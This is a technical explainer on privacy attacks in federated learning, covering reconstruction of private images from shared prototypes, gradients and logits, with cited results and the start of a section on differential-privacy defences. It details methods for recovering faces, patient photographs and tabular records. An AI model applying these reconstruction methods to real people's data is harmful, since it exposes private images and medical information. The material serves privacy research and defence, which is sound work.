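A generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code z, into an image. After training on many photographs, it produces a plausible picture for almost any ordinary code. The attacker keeps the generator and the encoder fixed and adjusts only the code:

z\* = argmin over z of ‖φ(G(z)) − p\*‖² + λ · R(z)

The reconstruction is G(z\*), the generator's output for the optimised code z\*. R(z) penalises codes unlike those used to train the generator, because such codes produce unrealistic images. The gradient runs back through the encoder as before, then through the generator to the code.

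The four-pixel encoder from earlier, which outputs the sum of pixels 1 and 2 and the sum of pixels 3 and 4, shows what this adds. Suppose that in all public images pixel 1 is nine times as bright as pixel 2, and pixel 4 is four times as bright as pixel 3. A generator trained on them needs only two numbers, a and b:

G(a, b) = (0.9a, 0.1a, 0.2b, 0.8b)

The private image (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8) has the embedding (1, 1). Pixel search from a black image ended at flat grey, but the generator matches this embedding only at a = b = 1, which gives the private image exactly. Both attacks used the same embedding, so the contrast between the pixels came entirely from the generator. If the private image had been (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2), its embedding would also have been (1, 1), and the attacker would have got the same picture, which would be wrong at every pixel. A generator therefore helps the attacker less,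 and misleads more, the more unusual the private image is.

### Training a decoder

The attacker can also train a decoder D on public images and their embeddings, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did:

D\* = argmin over D of Σ ‖D(φ(x)) − x‖², summed over public images x

The attacker computes the reconstruction D\*(p\*) by passing the prototype p\* through the trained decoder D\* once. Training the decoder requires embeddings of the public images, but not the encoder's weights. The decoder fits only one encoder, so it goes out of date if the federation retrains its encoder every round.

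A decoder trained on squared error produces blurry images because it learns to average the images that share an embedding, unless the attacker also trains it to produce sharp ones. Suppose half of the public images with the embedding (1, 1) are (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8) and the other half are (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2). The best decoder outputs their average, flat grey, which has a squared error of 0.5 whichever image is the private one. A generator that can produce both would return one of them, with an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. The decoder has the lower average error, even though its grey image shows none of the private image's detail.

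### Progressive feature optimisation

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a stronger generator search, progressive feature optimisation (PFO), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*. Split inference divides a trained network between a user's device and a server, as split learning does during training. The attacker is a semi-honest server that knows the whole network.

An ordinary generator search can fail because no code produces the private face. PFO gradually gives the search more freedom, using StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator:

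1. The attacker draws many random codes and optimises them to find a good starting point.
2. StyleGAN2 converts a code into a second set of numbers, w, that controls the style of the image. The attacker optimises w.
3. The attacker cuts the rest of the generator into blocks and optimises the numbers that pass from the first block to the second, together with w. The same step follows at each later join. Early blocks control the overall face and late ones the fine detail.

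With unlimited freedom at the late joins, the attack would be close to pixel search again. PFO therefore limits how far the numbers h at each join may move from their starting values h⁰:

Σ |h − h⁰| ≤ r

The values that satisfy this form an ℓ1 ball, and the attacker chooses its radius r for each join. The same kind of limit applies to w.

The main test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on 80,525 images of 3,000 people, and the generator was trained on the remaining images, which showed other people. Qiu and colleagues measured the reconstructions' peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. At 20 dB a typical pixel is off by about a tenth of the brightness range, and every additional 6 dB halves the error.

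| Attack | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search with smoothness penalty | 24.1 | 21.3 | 14.1 |
| Trained decoder | 25.1 | 23.0 | 20.8 |
| GLASS, an earlier generator search | 29.3 | 25.5 | 20.3 |
| PFO | 33.1 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| PFO with a generator trained on another face collection | 31.9 | 24.9 | 18.9 |

Pixel search falls behind as the split moves deeper, while the trained decoder almost catches up with PFO. The choice of public data also matters more at deeper splits. Switching the generator's data to FFHQ, another face collection, lowered reconstruction quality by 1.2 dB at the early split and 2.9 dB at the late one.

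Much of the gain at the late split comes from the limit on the search. Without the third stage, PSNR was 18.2 dB. Adding that stage without the limit raised PSNR only to 18.7 dB and made the pictures less similar to the originals on LPIPS, a distance designed to follow human judgement. With the limit, PSNR reached 21.8 dB. On larger images of 224 by 224 pixels, with a deeper ResNet-152 and the FFHQ generator, PFO reached 21.6 dB at the early split and 16.0 dB at the late one.

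These scores don't carry over to prototypes, because in split inference, including Xu and colleagues' tests of their risk score, the server receives a grid that keeps the layout of one image. The first stage of a standard ResNet-18 outputs 200,704 values for a 224-by-224 photograph, more than the photograph itself has, while a pooled prototype has 512.

### Diffusion models against CLIP and DINO

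A face generator only helps an attacker reconstruct faces. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on a very broad collection of images. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the attack estimates the finished picture, runs it through the encoder, and steers the next step so that the embedding moves towards the target.

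The test used 30 images from three collections. The table shows results for a CLIP vision transformer with 12 blocks. Better reconstructions have higher MS-SSIM, which is structural similarity measured at several scales, and lower LPIPS.

| Attack | LPIPS after block 3 | LPIPS after block 12 | MS-SSIM after block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search with smoothness penalty | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
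| Diffusion model trained only on bedrooms | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Trained decoder | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

After block 3, the choice of diffusion model made almost no difference, because the encoder's output still determined the picture. After block 12, Stable Diffusion improved LPIPS by 0.40 over pixel search, while the bedroom model improved it by only 0.10. Most of the gain after block 12 therefore depended on what the diffusion model had learned about the kind of image being reconstructed. The trained decoder scored better than Stable Diffusion on structure and worse on LPIPS, much like the grey average in the four-pixel example.

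Even after block 12, the attacker had a separate vector for each of the 196 patches. When the client shuffled these vectors, pixel search failed outright. The diffusion attack got worse, though some of its pictures kept key features of the originals. Pooling removes more information than shuffling because it also merges the vectors.

*TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) also attacked the full set of CLIP vectors. It used IP-Adapter, a small trained network that feeds CLIP vectors into Stable Diffusion and so acts as a decoder. The published examples reproduce layout, pose, and apparent age, gender, skin tone and facial expression.

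Attacks on single vectors are closer to the federated case, but their results are much weaker. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) reconstructs an image from DINOv2's single summary vector. Like Salami and colleagues' first test, it generates the image with an initially untrained network, which acts as a mild prior. The result had the texture of a dog but not its pose or position, because DINO's training rewards the encoder for giving the same summary vector to differently cropped and flipped versions of an image.

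An attacker can still learn much about an image without recovering its layout. In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked single vectors from CLIP and three other embedding models, without access to the models' weights. Using up to 10,000 images, they fitted a linear map from each model's embeddings to those that an off-the-shelf diffusion model accepts. The diffusion model then generated rough pictures, in which a vision-language model found nearly half of the objects it had found in the originals. The label "dog" on a prototype already reveals the dog, but an attack like this might also reveal a child next to it. The attack needs some images together with their embeddings from the victim's encoder, which a FedProto server wouldn't normally have.

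What the encoder learned may matter more than which attack is used. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) ran four attacks on single pooled vectors of faces: one used a diffusion model, one searched a generator's latent space, one used a trained generator, and one worked from similarity scores. An attack counted as successful if a separate face-recognition network accepted the reconstruction as the same person. Success rates were 67% to 100% for embeddings from face-recognition encoders, but between zero and a few percent for those from CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD, an encoder for detecting copied images.

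That is reassuring for federations that use CLIP, but only about identity, since the test ignored clothing and background. George and colleagues also warn that a failed inversion doesn't prove privacy, and another of their experiments supports this. They trained a linear classifier to decide whether two embeddings came from the same person. With CLIP embeddings from CelebA, it recognised 16% to 20% of same-person pairs at a threshold meant to let through one wrong match in 10,000. The CLIP embeddings therefore retained some identity information that none of the four inversion attacks turned into a recognisable face.

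### Patients' faces from single vectors

GestaltMatcher helps doctors diagnose rare genetic disorders from facial photographs. In *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images*, Ünal, Baykara and colleagues (2025) built a federated version in which hospitals jointly train an encoder and compare patients by their embeddings. They trained a decoder to show why hospitals shouldn't simply exchange these embeddings.

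The decoder expands a patient's 512-number embedding into a 7-by-7 grid and enlarges it step by step into a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels. Ünal and colleagues trained it on the study's training and validation images, then applied it to embeddings of test patients. The reconstructions revealed the patients' gender, and one of the two published examples closely resembles the patient. The other is less accurate, but the patient's features are so distinctive that the picture could still identify them.

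The attacker in this scenario is another hospital. It needs the shared encoder, which every participant has, along with the victim's embeddings and enough faces to train a decoder. Getting enough faces would be hard, because the decoder in the experiment was trained on images that in practice would be spread across all the hospitals. A public collection of faces might work instead, but this wasn't tested. The encoder is a face-recognition model, which fits George and colleagues' finding that such encoders are easy to invert.

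Ünal and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and reported no scores. All the photographs are cropped and aligned, so an average face would look somewhat like many patients. If the pictures showed the correct gender more often than chance, that information must have come from the embeddings, but the paper doesn't report how often they did.

The attack used one embedding per patient. Some prototypes would be just as exposed in a prototype federation with the same data. A syndrome counts as rare in this dataset if it has fewer than seven images, so with eight hospitals nearly every prototype of a rare syndrome would be computed from one or two photographs.

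The service hides the embeddings with random masks and gives the server only their dot products. This protection assumes that nobody colludes. If the server obtained 512 linearly independent embeddings from one hospital, their dot products with any other patient's embedding would give it 512 equations for that embedding's 512 numbers. It could then solve for the embedding and run it through a decoder.

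### When the decoder is already public

*Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* presents FedKT-CSD, a method in which clients use a public autoencoder. The attacker doesn't have to train anything, because the autoencoder comes with a decoder. The autoencoder was trained to compress images while keeping what the decoder needs to redraw them. By default, it turns a 64-by-64 image into 128 numbers, and sending those numbers would amount to sending a compressed copy of the image.

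Clients send only class totals, and secure aggregation hides each client's share. The server adds noise and fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. It then draws new vectors from these distributions and decodes them into synthetic images for training a classifier. The decoder is useful here because the vectors it decodes don't belong to any client. The synthetic satellite images show green forests and gridded housing, but no fine detail.

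How well the noise hides the images depends on class size. At the default privacy setting (ε = 10), the published formula adds noise with a standard deviation of about 63 to each position of a class's total, while one image typically contributes about 1. If the class has only one image, the noise hides it. In ImageNette, a small set of photographs with about 950 images per class, the noise in the mean is only about 0.07 per position, so information about the class as a whole remains.

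However, this protects the images only from people who see the server's output. According to the introduction, clients protect their own statistics, but in the algorithm the server adds the noise after aggregation, so it sees the exact totals first. If only one image in the federation belongs to a class, the total for that class is that image's embedding (shortened if it was unusually long), and the server can decode it in one step. The reported membership inference test, with an AUC of 0.501, was run on the synthetic images and does not test this case.

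### Telling recovered detail from invented detail

A realistic reconstruction is harder to judge than one that looks like noise. If it shows a cat on a red cushion, the cushion may come from the embedding, or the generator may have added it because its training data included many cats on cushions.

Comparing the reconstruction with the private image shows whether the cushion is right, but not where that detail came from. The line-up proposed earlier, which compares the reconstruction with other images of the class, shows whether it resembles this cat more than other cats. To find the source of a detail, researchers can repeat the attack with the wrong embedding, changing nothing else.

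In the four-pixel example, the right embedding, (1, 1), gave (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8), while a wrong one, (0.6, 1), gives (0.54, 0.06, 0.2, 0.8). The total brightness of pixels 1 and 2 fell from 1 to 0.6, so that total came from the embedding. Pixel 1 is still nine times as bright as pixel 2, so that ratio came from the generator.

The choice of wrong embedding affects how much the attack seems to recover. Suppose a reconstruction scores 0.60 for similarity to the private cat, and the same attack scores 0.25 when it starts from a random vector and 0.55 when it starts from the embedding of a different cat. The attack seems to have recovered a great deal compared with the random vector, but the comparison with the other cat shows that only 0.05 of the similarity is specific to the private cat and the rest is common to cats in general. Random vectors are also a weak control because real images may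 never produce similar embeddings, so the generator may return nonsense. As before, the similarity measure must not rely on the encoder under attack.

*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* contains a good model for this test, although it aimed to improve image generation. The researchers kept an image's DINOv2 patch vectors and the decoder fixed, and replaced only the four register tokens with those of another image. In 19 of 20 swaps the output's brightness moved towards the other image's, and in all 20 a measure of sharpness did. The decoder evidently got these properties at least partly from the tokens.

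An attacker can't check a reconstruction against the private image, but can compare reconstructions from different starting points. Fort and Whitaker show two reconstructions from each CLIP embedding that share their main elements and style but differ in fine details. Details that change between runs are probably invented, but those that stay the same may be too, since the four-pixel generator returns the same ratio every time.

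The attacker can also edit the reconstruction, for instance by changing the cushion from red to blue, and embed it again. If the embedding barely changes, it contains little information about the cushion's colour, and the red probably came from the generator. The edited picture has to look natural, because a clumsy edit could add faint patterns that change the embedding on their own.

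## How does the attack compare with gradient leakage and model inversion?

Prototype inversion, gradient leakage and model inversion all adjust a synthetic image until it produces a target result in a neural network, but each has a different target. In prototype inversion, the image has to reproduce an embedding that the client uploaded. In gradient leakage, it has to reproduce the change that the private images caused in the model's weights. In model inversion, a trained model only has to assign the image to a certain class.

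Gradient leakage can recover private images exactly from the gradient of one training step, while model inversion usually recovers only a typical member of a class from a trained model. A prototype reveals an intermediate amount, and whether it is closer to a gradient or a trained model depends largely on the class size.

### Matching a gradient instead of an embedding

Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced gradient leakage in 2019. Suppose a client takes one training step on a private image and sends the server the gradient g\*, which contains, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss changes with that weight. The server has the model because it sent it out. It searches for an image x that would have produced the same gradient:

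x̂ = argmin over x of D(∇ℓ(x, y), g\*) + λ · TV(x)

Here ℓ is the training loss, y is the label, D is a distance and TV is total variation. Replacing the gradients with embeddings gives the prototype loss from earlier. Zhu, Liu and Han used the squared distance with no smoothness penalty, and optimised the label together with the image. In 2020 Jonas Geiping and colleagues switched to cosine distance, added total variation and attacked larger images on ResNets. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the objective has hardly changed since.

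Most gradient leakage attackers now work out the label first. At the output for class k, the gradient is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the probability the model gives the class and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For a single image, only the correct class has a negative value, which identifies the label, as Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) explain in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*. An attacker using prototypes can skip this step because each prototype arrives with its label.

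A gradient is much larger than a prototype. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so its gradient has about 78 numbers for every pixel value in a 224-by-224 photograph. By that count, a gradient could determine a single image, which an embedding cannot. But many of the gradient's numbers are redundant, and the client usually averages the gradient over a batch of images. Searching for an image that matches a gradient is also slower than searching for one that matches a prototype, because at every step the attacker has to compute a gradient and how it changes with each pixel.

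### Dividing one gradient by another

For a fully connected layer, the attacker can sometimes skip the search. A neuron in such a layer computes z = w · x + b, where x is the layer's input, w the neuron's weights and b its bias. If c is the derivative of the loss with respect to z, the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂w = c · x  and  ∂ℓ/∂b = c

so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns x. Take the four-pixel image (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8) and c = −0.5. The weight gradient is (−0.45, −0.05, −0.1, −0.4), the bias gradient is −0.5, and the division gives the image back exactly. The attacker doesn't need to know c.

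A second image in the batch can make this reconstruction fail. Suppose a flat grey image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), activates the same neuron with c = 0.25. The gradients add up to (−0.325, 0.075, 0.025, −0.275) for the weights and −0.25 for the bias, and the division gives (1.3, −0.3, −0.1, 1.1). None of these is a valid pixel value, since two are below 0 (black) and two are above 1 (white).

Most classifiers end with a fully connected layer, called the classifier head, although few modern image encoders start with one. The head takes the embedding r as input and produces one score per class. Its gradient for class k is (pₖ − yₖ) · r for the weights and pₖ − yₖ for the bias, so dividing the first by the second gives r. A client that sends the gradient for a single image therefore reveals that image's embedding, just as it would by uploading the prototype of a class with one image.

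If the batch contains several images of a class, the division returns a weighted average of their embeddings. The weights depend on how wrong the model was about each image. Take the earlier example of a cat on a sofa with the embedding (0, 2) and a cat in a garden with the embedding (2, 0). If the model gives both a 50% probability of being a cat, the attacker gets (1, 1), which is exactly the prototype. If the model is 90% sure about the sofa cat and 50% sure about the garden cat, the attacker gets (1.67, 0.33), which is much closer to the garden cat. A gradient therefore exposes badly classified images more than others, while a prototype gives every image the same weight. (Images of other classes also enter the mixture, with the opposite sign, if the model gives them some probability of being a cat.)

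When the encoder is frozen and the client trains only the head with plain gradient steps, this leak remains even if the client takes several steps before uploading. Each step adds another weighted sum of the same embeddings, so the total change in a class's weights divided by the total change in its bias is still a weighted combination of those embeddings. Clients that train a linear head on a frozen CLIP encoder this way are therefore sending something close to prototypes.

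### From gradient to embedding to image

*Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang, Chen and Li, 2022) describes a two-step attack. The attacker first reads the embeddings from the gradient of the head's weights, then optimises one image to match each embedding. The second step is prototype inversion with a class size of 1. The attacker doesn't divide by the bias gradient, so the first step recovers only the direction of each embedding. This is enough for the second step because it uses cosine distance.

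The first step works when an image's own embedding dominates the gradient for its class. In the paper's example, a batch has two images, and the model gives the first a 30% probability of belonging to its correct class and the second a 20% probability of belonging to that same class. The gradient for the class is then proportional to −0.7 r₁ + 0.2 r₂. If the embeddings r₁ and r₂ have equal length and are at right angles, the gradient's cosine similarity to r₁ is 0.96 (ignoring the sign). If the probabilities had been 99% and 1%, the gradient would have contained equal parts of both embeddings, and the similarity would have been 0.71.

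Embeddings are therefore harder to recover when the model is confident and accurate. Adversarial training removes some of that protection, because its altered images lower the model's confidence in the correct class. It also makes encoders easier to invert, so it helps the attacker both recover embeddings and reconstruct images from them.

Zhang, Chen and Li tested this on ImageNet photographs with pretrained classifiers. They placed each of 5,000 photographs in five random batches and counted only the best of the five attempts. With ResNet-18 and batches of 256, the attacker recovered about 3,500 embeddings almost perfectly from the adversarially trained model and fewer than 1,000 from the ordinary one. To reconstruct the photographs, they ran 5,000 optimisation steps for each one from five random starts, with a small smoothness penalty. Many reconstructions from adversarially trained models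 clearly showed the object, and one also showed the branches around a bird, while those from ordinary models were uninterpretable patterns.

The failure on ordinary models is consistent with the unrecognisable pictures in the MPFT test, which used a different encoder and no smoothness penalty. The successes show that a single pooled embedding can reveal a private photograph when the encoder is easy to invert.

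The attack also assumes that no two images in a batch have the same label. The team considers this reasonable for a batch of 256 drawn from 1,000 classes, but if such a batch were random, more than a fifth of its images would share a label with another image. Federated clients often hold only a few classes, so most of their batches would contain repeated labels. The attacker would then recover blends of several embeddings, much like prototypes computed from only a few images.

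### Whole batches from a single step

The division trick also works directly on images if the network's first layer is fully connected. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) used it to recover whole batches. The networks in the paper use ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs, so an image that leaves a neuron at zero contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the division recovers that image exactly.

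The attacker then computes the gradient that this image would have produced and subtracts it from the total. A neuron that two images had activated may now have only one left, so the attacker can divide again to recover that image and subtract its gradient too. The process continues until every remaining neuron mixes at least two unknown images.

Subtracting a wrong image would corrupt every later step, so the attacker checks each candidate first. The attacker runs the candidate through the model with every possible label and compares the resulting bias gradients with the ones the client sent. They fit only when the candidate is a real training image with its own label, not a blend of images, so the attacker knows which recoveries are exact without seeing the originals. Prototype inversion has no such check, because a meaningless image can also match the features perfectly.

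The following recovery rates are for a server that sent out the model without tampering with it:

| Batch size | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 48.4% |
| 128 | 94.7% | 66.6% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 17.5% | 21.5% | 0.2% |

A server that tampers with the model can do better. One such server chose the first layer's biases using a single batch of similar images, and it recovered 98.7% of CIFAR-10 batches of 350 images.

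The attack recovers unusual images first. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive rounds and then stopped, for a total of 61. Typical images tend to activate the same neurons as one another, so the attacker can rarely isolate one. Membership inference on prototypes is also biased towards unusual images.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi call the network honestly trained, meaning only that the server hadn't manipulated it. The network had two fully connected layers and random starting weights, and the client took one gradient step. They leave convolutional networks and training with several local steps to future work. A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions, so its gradient mixes patches even when the batch contains a single image. Their result shows that one gradient step can leak an entire batch, but it is weak evidence about the encoders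 used in federations that share prototypes.

### After several local steps

In most federations, clients take many steps before they send anything. The attacker sees only the total change, and each step after the first started from weights that the attacker never saw. The usual answer is to simulate the client's training on synthetic images and match the end result, which costs more with every simulated step. (*NL-SME* (2025) describes an attack that avoids this replay and needs only two gradient evaluations per iteration.)

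Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, ran Geiping's attack on a ResNet-18 that clients had trained on CIFAR-100 for one to five epochs. The best reconstruction had a PSNR of 15.2 dB, meaning a typical pixel was off by about a sixth of the brightness range. In that test, the server knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so it could replay the client's training. When it treated the whole update as a single gradient, PSNR was 10.5 to 11.6 dB. A year earlier, Zhu, Huang and Xie tested nine attacks in realistic federated training and found none that worked well without damaging the model.

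Repeated labels also make gradient leakage harder. Guo and colleagues attacked single-step gradients from batches of four CIFAR-10 images. The reconstructions had a PSNR of 22.0 dB when all four labels differed and 14.0 dB when they were the same, because images of the same class produce similar gradients. A client with only two or three classes is therefore harder to attack than the clients in the usual benchmark.

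The same team ran a control like the one suggested earlier for prototypes. They attacked with a pretrained image generator, then repeated the attack with random noise in place of the client's gradient. As long as the attacker knew the label, the generator still produced a convincing picture of the right kind of object. A similar picture from a real gradient is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that a server that follows the protocol is unlikely to recover images from modern, performance-optimised networks, even at a batch size of one. They made an effort to attack strongly. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which keeps a running average of each layer's activations, and the client sends that average along with its update. By default the new average is 90% old average and 10% current batch, so the server can compute

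batch average = 10 · new − 9 · old

The same subtraction extracts a single embedding from two successive prototypes. The exact averages make the attack stronger, but most of the networks still resisted it.

Their conclusion doesn't cover attackers with a learned image prior. GradViT, an earlier attack, used a second pretrained network as its prior and reconstructed 224-by-224 images from the gradients of vision transformers.

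Valadi and colleagues also developed a test for why an attack fails. Someone who has the private image moves in a straight line from the attacker's starting image to the private one, checking at every point whether the loss favours that direction over random ones. If it doesn't, a better search is unlikely to help. Researchers could apply the test to failed prototype inversions, but passing it wouldn't prove that recovery is possible. In the four-pixel example, the loss falls steadily from black to the private image, but even faster from black to flat grey.

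Federations increasingly fine-tune large pretrained models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so each client sends far fewer numbers. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (November 2026), Badiya, Manna and colleagues attacked a vision transformer tuned this way. The reconstructed patches came out jumbled because the frozen model gave the attacker little information about where each one belonged. To solve this, the server prescribes a model with extra trainable position vectors in each block, whose gradients show how the patches fit together. The attacker also has a generator trained on similar images.

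For one CIFAR-10 image and one training step, switching to an architecture that leaks more raised PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 dB, so a typical pixel is off by about a twentieth of the range. With batches of four images, PSNR rose from 12.1 to 21.0 dB. The team calls the server honest-but-curious, but lets it choose this leakier architecture.

Local training removed most of the gain. When each client held 16 images and took two to eight steps, the attack reached only 13.1 to 13.6 dB. An older attack without the generator did slightly better, at about 14 dB.

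Tabular data are more exposed than images because networks for tabular data often begin with a fully connected layer. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes an attack on clients with 1,024 income records each. Although the clients took several local steps, after 30 rounds the attacker had recovered exact copies of at least a quarter of the records, and more than half in most settings. The learning rate was only 0.0001, so the weights probably moved little between steps, which would have helped the attacker.

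Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose sensitive data, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tabular data, so the reassuring results on images would not have shown whether its weights could expose sensitive data.

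### What does a trained model reveal about a class?

Model inversion doesn't need an update from any particular client. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart showed that an attacker with a face-recognition model and a person's name could produce a recognisable picture of that person. The attacker adjusts an image until the model is as sure as possible that it belongs to the target class k:

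x̂ = argmin over x of 1 − pₖ(x)

Model inversion produces a class representative, which need not resemble any one training image. Suppose a model for four-pixel images was trained on two cats, (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4), and scores how cat-like an image is by subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1. The most cat-like image has pixel 1 at 1 and pixel 2 at 0, while pixels 3 and 4 stay at the attacker's starting values. This image exaggerates whatever separates cats from the other classes, and it matches neither cat nor their average.

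As with averaged prototypes, the harm is greatest when a class consists of one person's images, because the class representative then shows that person, even though it matches no actual photograph.

Prototype inversion and model inversion both optimise an image through a fixed network, and both target a class. But a prototype contains 512 numbers computed directly from one client's images, whereas a class probability is a single number from a model that may have been trained on every client's data. When a client has only one image of a class, the prototype is the same vector that a gradient leakage attack gets by dividing the gradients of a classifier head. When the class is large, the attacker can at best expect to reconstruct a representative image of it.

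In that case, the attacker may learn little from the prototype that a trained model doesn't already reveal. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho found that, late in training, the head's weights for each class point in nearly the same direction as the mean embedding of that class, once the overall mean is subtracted. Anyone with the finished model has something close to a global prototype for every class. A client's own prototype adds information about how that client's images differ from everybody else's.

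### Faces from shared predictions

In some federations, clients share raw class scores, called logits, instead of weights or embeddings. In FedMD, each client runs its own model on the same public set of images and sends the logits to the server. The server averages them, and the clients then train their models to match the average. Clients send nothing computed directly from a private image.

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, nevertheless recovered faces from these scores. Their paired-logits attack works as follows:

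1. The server trains a model of its own on the public images.
2. For each public image of a person who is not a target, it pairs the scores from its own model with those from the client's model, after converting both into probabilities.
3. It trains an inversion network to turn each pair back into the image it came from.
4. It works out which pair a private photograph of the target person would produce, and gives that pair to the inversion network.

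The last step relies on a difference in confidence between the client's model and the server's. The client's model was trained on the private photographs and should classify them with high confidence, so the attacker sets its probability for the target class to 1. The server's model was not trained on them and should be less confident, so the attacker sets its probability for the target class to e^(1/α) / (J − 1 + e^(1/α)), where J is the number of classes and α controls the confidence, and divides the rest equally among the other classes.

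The inversion network can learn something about a person it has never seen because the scores reflect resemblance between people. If a client's model gives a stranger's photograph a small probability of being the target, the stranger probably looks a little like the target. The attack softens the probabilities so that these small values have more influence.

With ten clients, the attack succeeded for 74.5%, 63.5% and 79.0% of 200 target people on three face collections, compared with 7%, 0% and 10% for an earlier attack. An attack counted as successful if the reconstruction was closer to the average of the target's private photographs than to the average for any other person or any public class. This test is similar to the line-up proposed earlier for prototypes, but it uses averages instead of individual photographs. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that they recover a representative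 of each person, not an exact image.

The attacker had considerable help from the public collection, which included other pictures of the same people, either blurred, taken when they were younger, or with a mask over the face. The attack can use these pictures to estimate the target's face in advance, but it also worked without this estimate, with success rates of 70.0%, 65.5% and 76.5%. Labels on the public images mattered more. In a variant of FedMD with unlabelled public images, the success rate for masked faces was only 15.5%.

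In *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) used shared scores to copy a client's model instead of reconstructing images. The server trains its own network to reproduce the client's scores from the last few rounds, giving the most recent ones more weight, and doesn't need to know the design of the client's model. In a test with handwritten characters, the copy classified 83.8% of the private test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for the client's own model.

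The server's copy scored close to the client's model even when the public images were unrelated to the private ones. When the clients' private data were house numbers and the public images were CIFAR-10 objects, the copy scored 53.8% and the client's model 53.6%. The client's model did much worse with unrelated public images than with related ones, where it scored 71.1%.

An attacker could run model inversion or membership inference on the copied model. The copy would be less useful for inverting a prototype, because two models can make identical predictions from different embeddings. For example, if one model swaps the first two numbers of every embedding and its head swaps the corresponding weights, every prediction stays the same. An image optimised to match the prototype through the copied model would then match the wrong target.

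### The attacks side by side

| Attack | What the attacker observes | Size | What the attacker must know | What it has recovered | What hinders it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype inversion | A client's mean embedding for a class | Often 512 numbers per class | The encoder | Matching features; recognisable images from some single embeddings | Large classes, a private encoder |
| Gradient leakage, one step | The gradient for a batch | One number per trained weight (about 12 million for ResNet-18) | The model | Exact images if the first layer is fully connected, otherwise approximations | Large batches, repeated labels, deep networks |
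| Gradient leakage, several steps | The total change in the weights | The same | The model and, ideally, the training settings | Rough images; exact records from tables | More local training |
| Model inversion | A trained model | The same, if the attacker has the weights | The class to aim for | A class representative | Classes that mix many people |
| Paired-logits attack | A client's scores on public images | One number per class for each public image | The public images | A representative face | Unlabelled public images |

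In some federations, the server can use more than one of these attacks. Clients in ReBaFL and ProtoFSSL, for example, send both model changes and prototypes. The server can attack each separately or use them together. To use them together, it takes the encoder it gets from the model changes and searches for a set of images that reproduces the model change and whose embeddings average to the prototype.

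The ReBaFL paper tested only attacks on the prototypes, so its failed reconstructions don't show that the whole method is safe. Takahashi and colleagues similarly note that methods that send both scores and gradients remain open to existing gradient attacks. ProtoFSSL's clients are more exposed than ReBaFL's because their prototypes average far fewer images.

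## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A client can add noise to its prototypes, hide them from the server inside a sum over many clients, or withhold those that average too few images. Only noise can guarantee protection against every attack on the uploaded numbers, including future attacks with better image priors. The guarantee holds only if the client first limits the length of its embeddings, and several published methods skip that step. Noise also degrades the prototypes of small classes most, and those classes most need protection.

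### Clip, average, add noise

Wang and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which the client runs for each class:

1. Shorten every embedding longer than a limit R to length R, and leave the others alone. This step is called clipping.
2. Average the clipped embeddings.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise to each number in the average, and upload the result.

Clipping embeddings to a maximum length R limits how far one image can move the prototype, which is the average of n embeddings. The largest change comes from replacing an embedding of length R with its opposite, which moves the prototype by 2R/n. This distance is the prototype's sensitivity. The client adds noise with standard deviation σ · 2R/n at each position, choosing the multiplier σ according to the privacy guarantee it wants.

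That guarantee is local differential privacy. It is "local" because the client adds the noise itself and need not trust the server. Let D and D′ be two versions of a client's data that differ in one example, M the procedure above, and S any set of possible uploads. Then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

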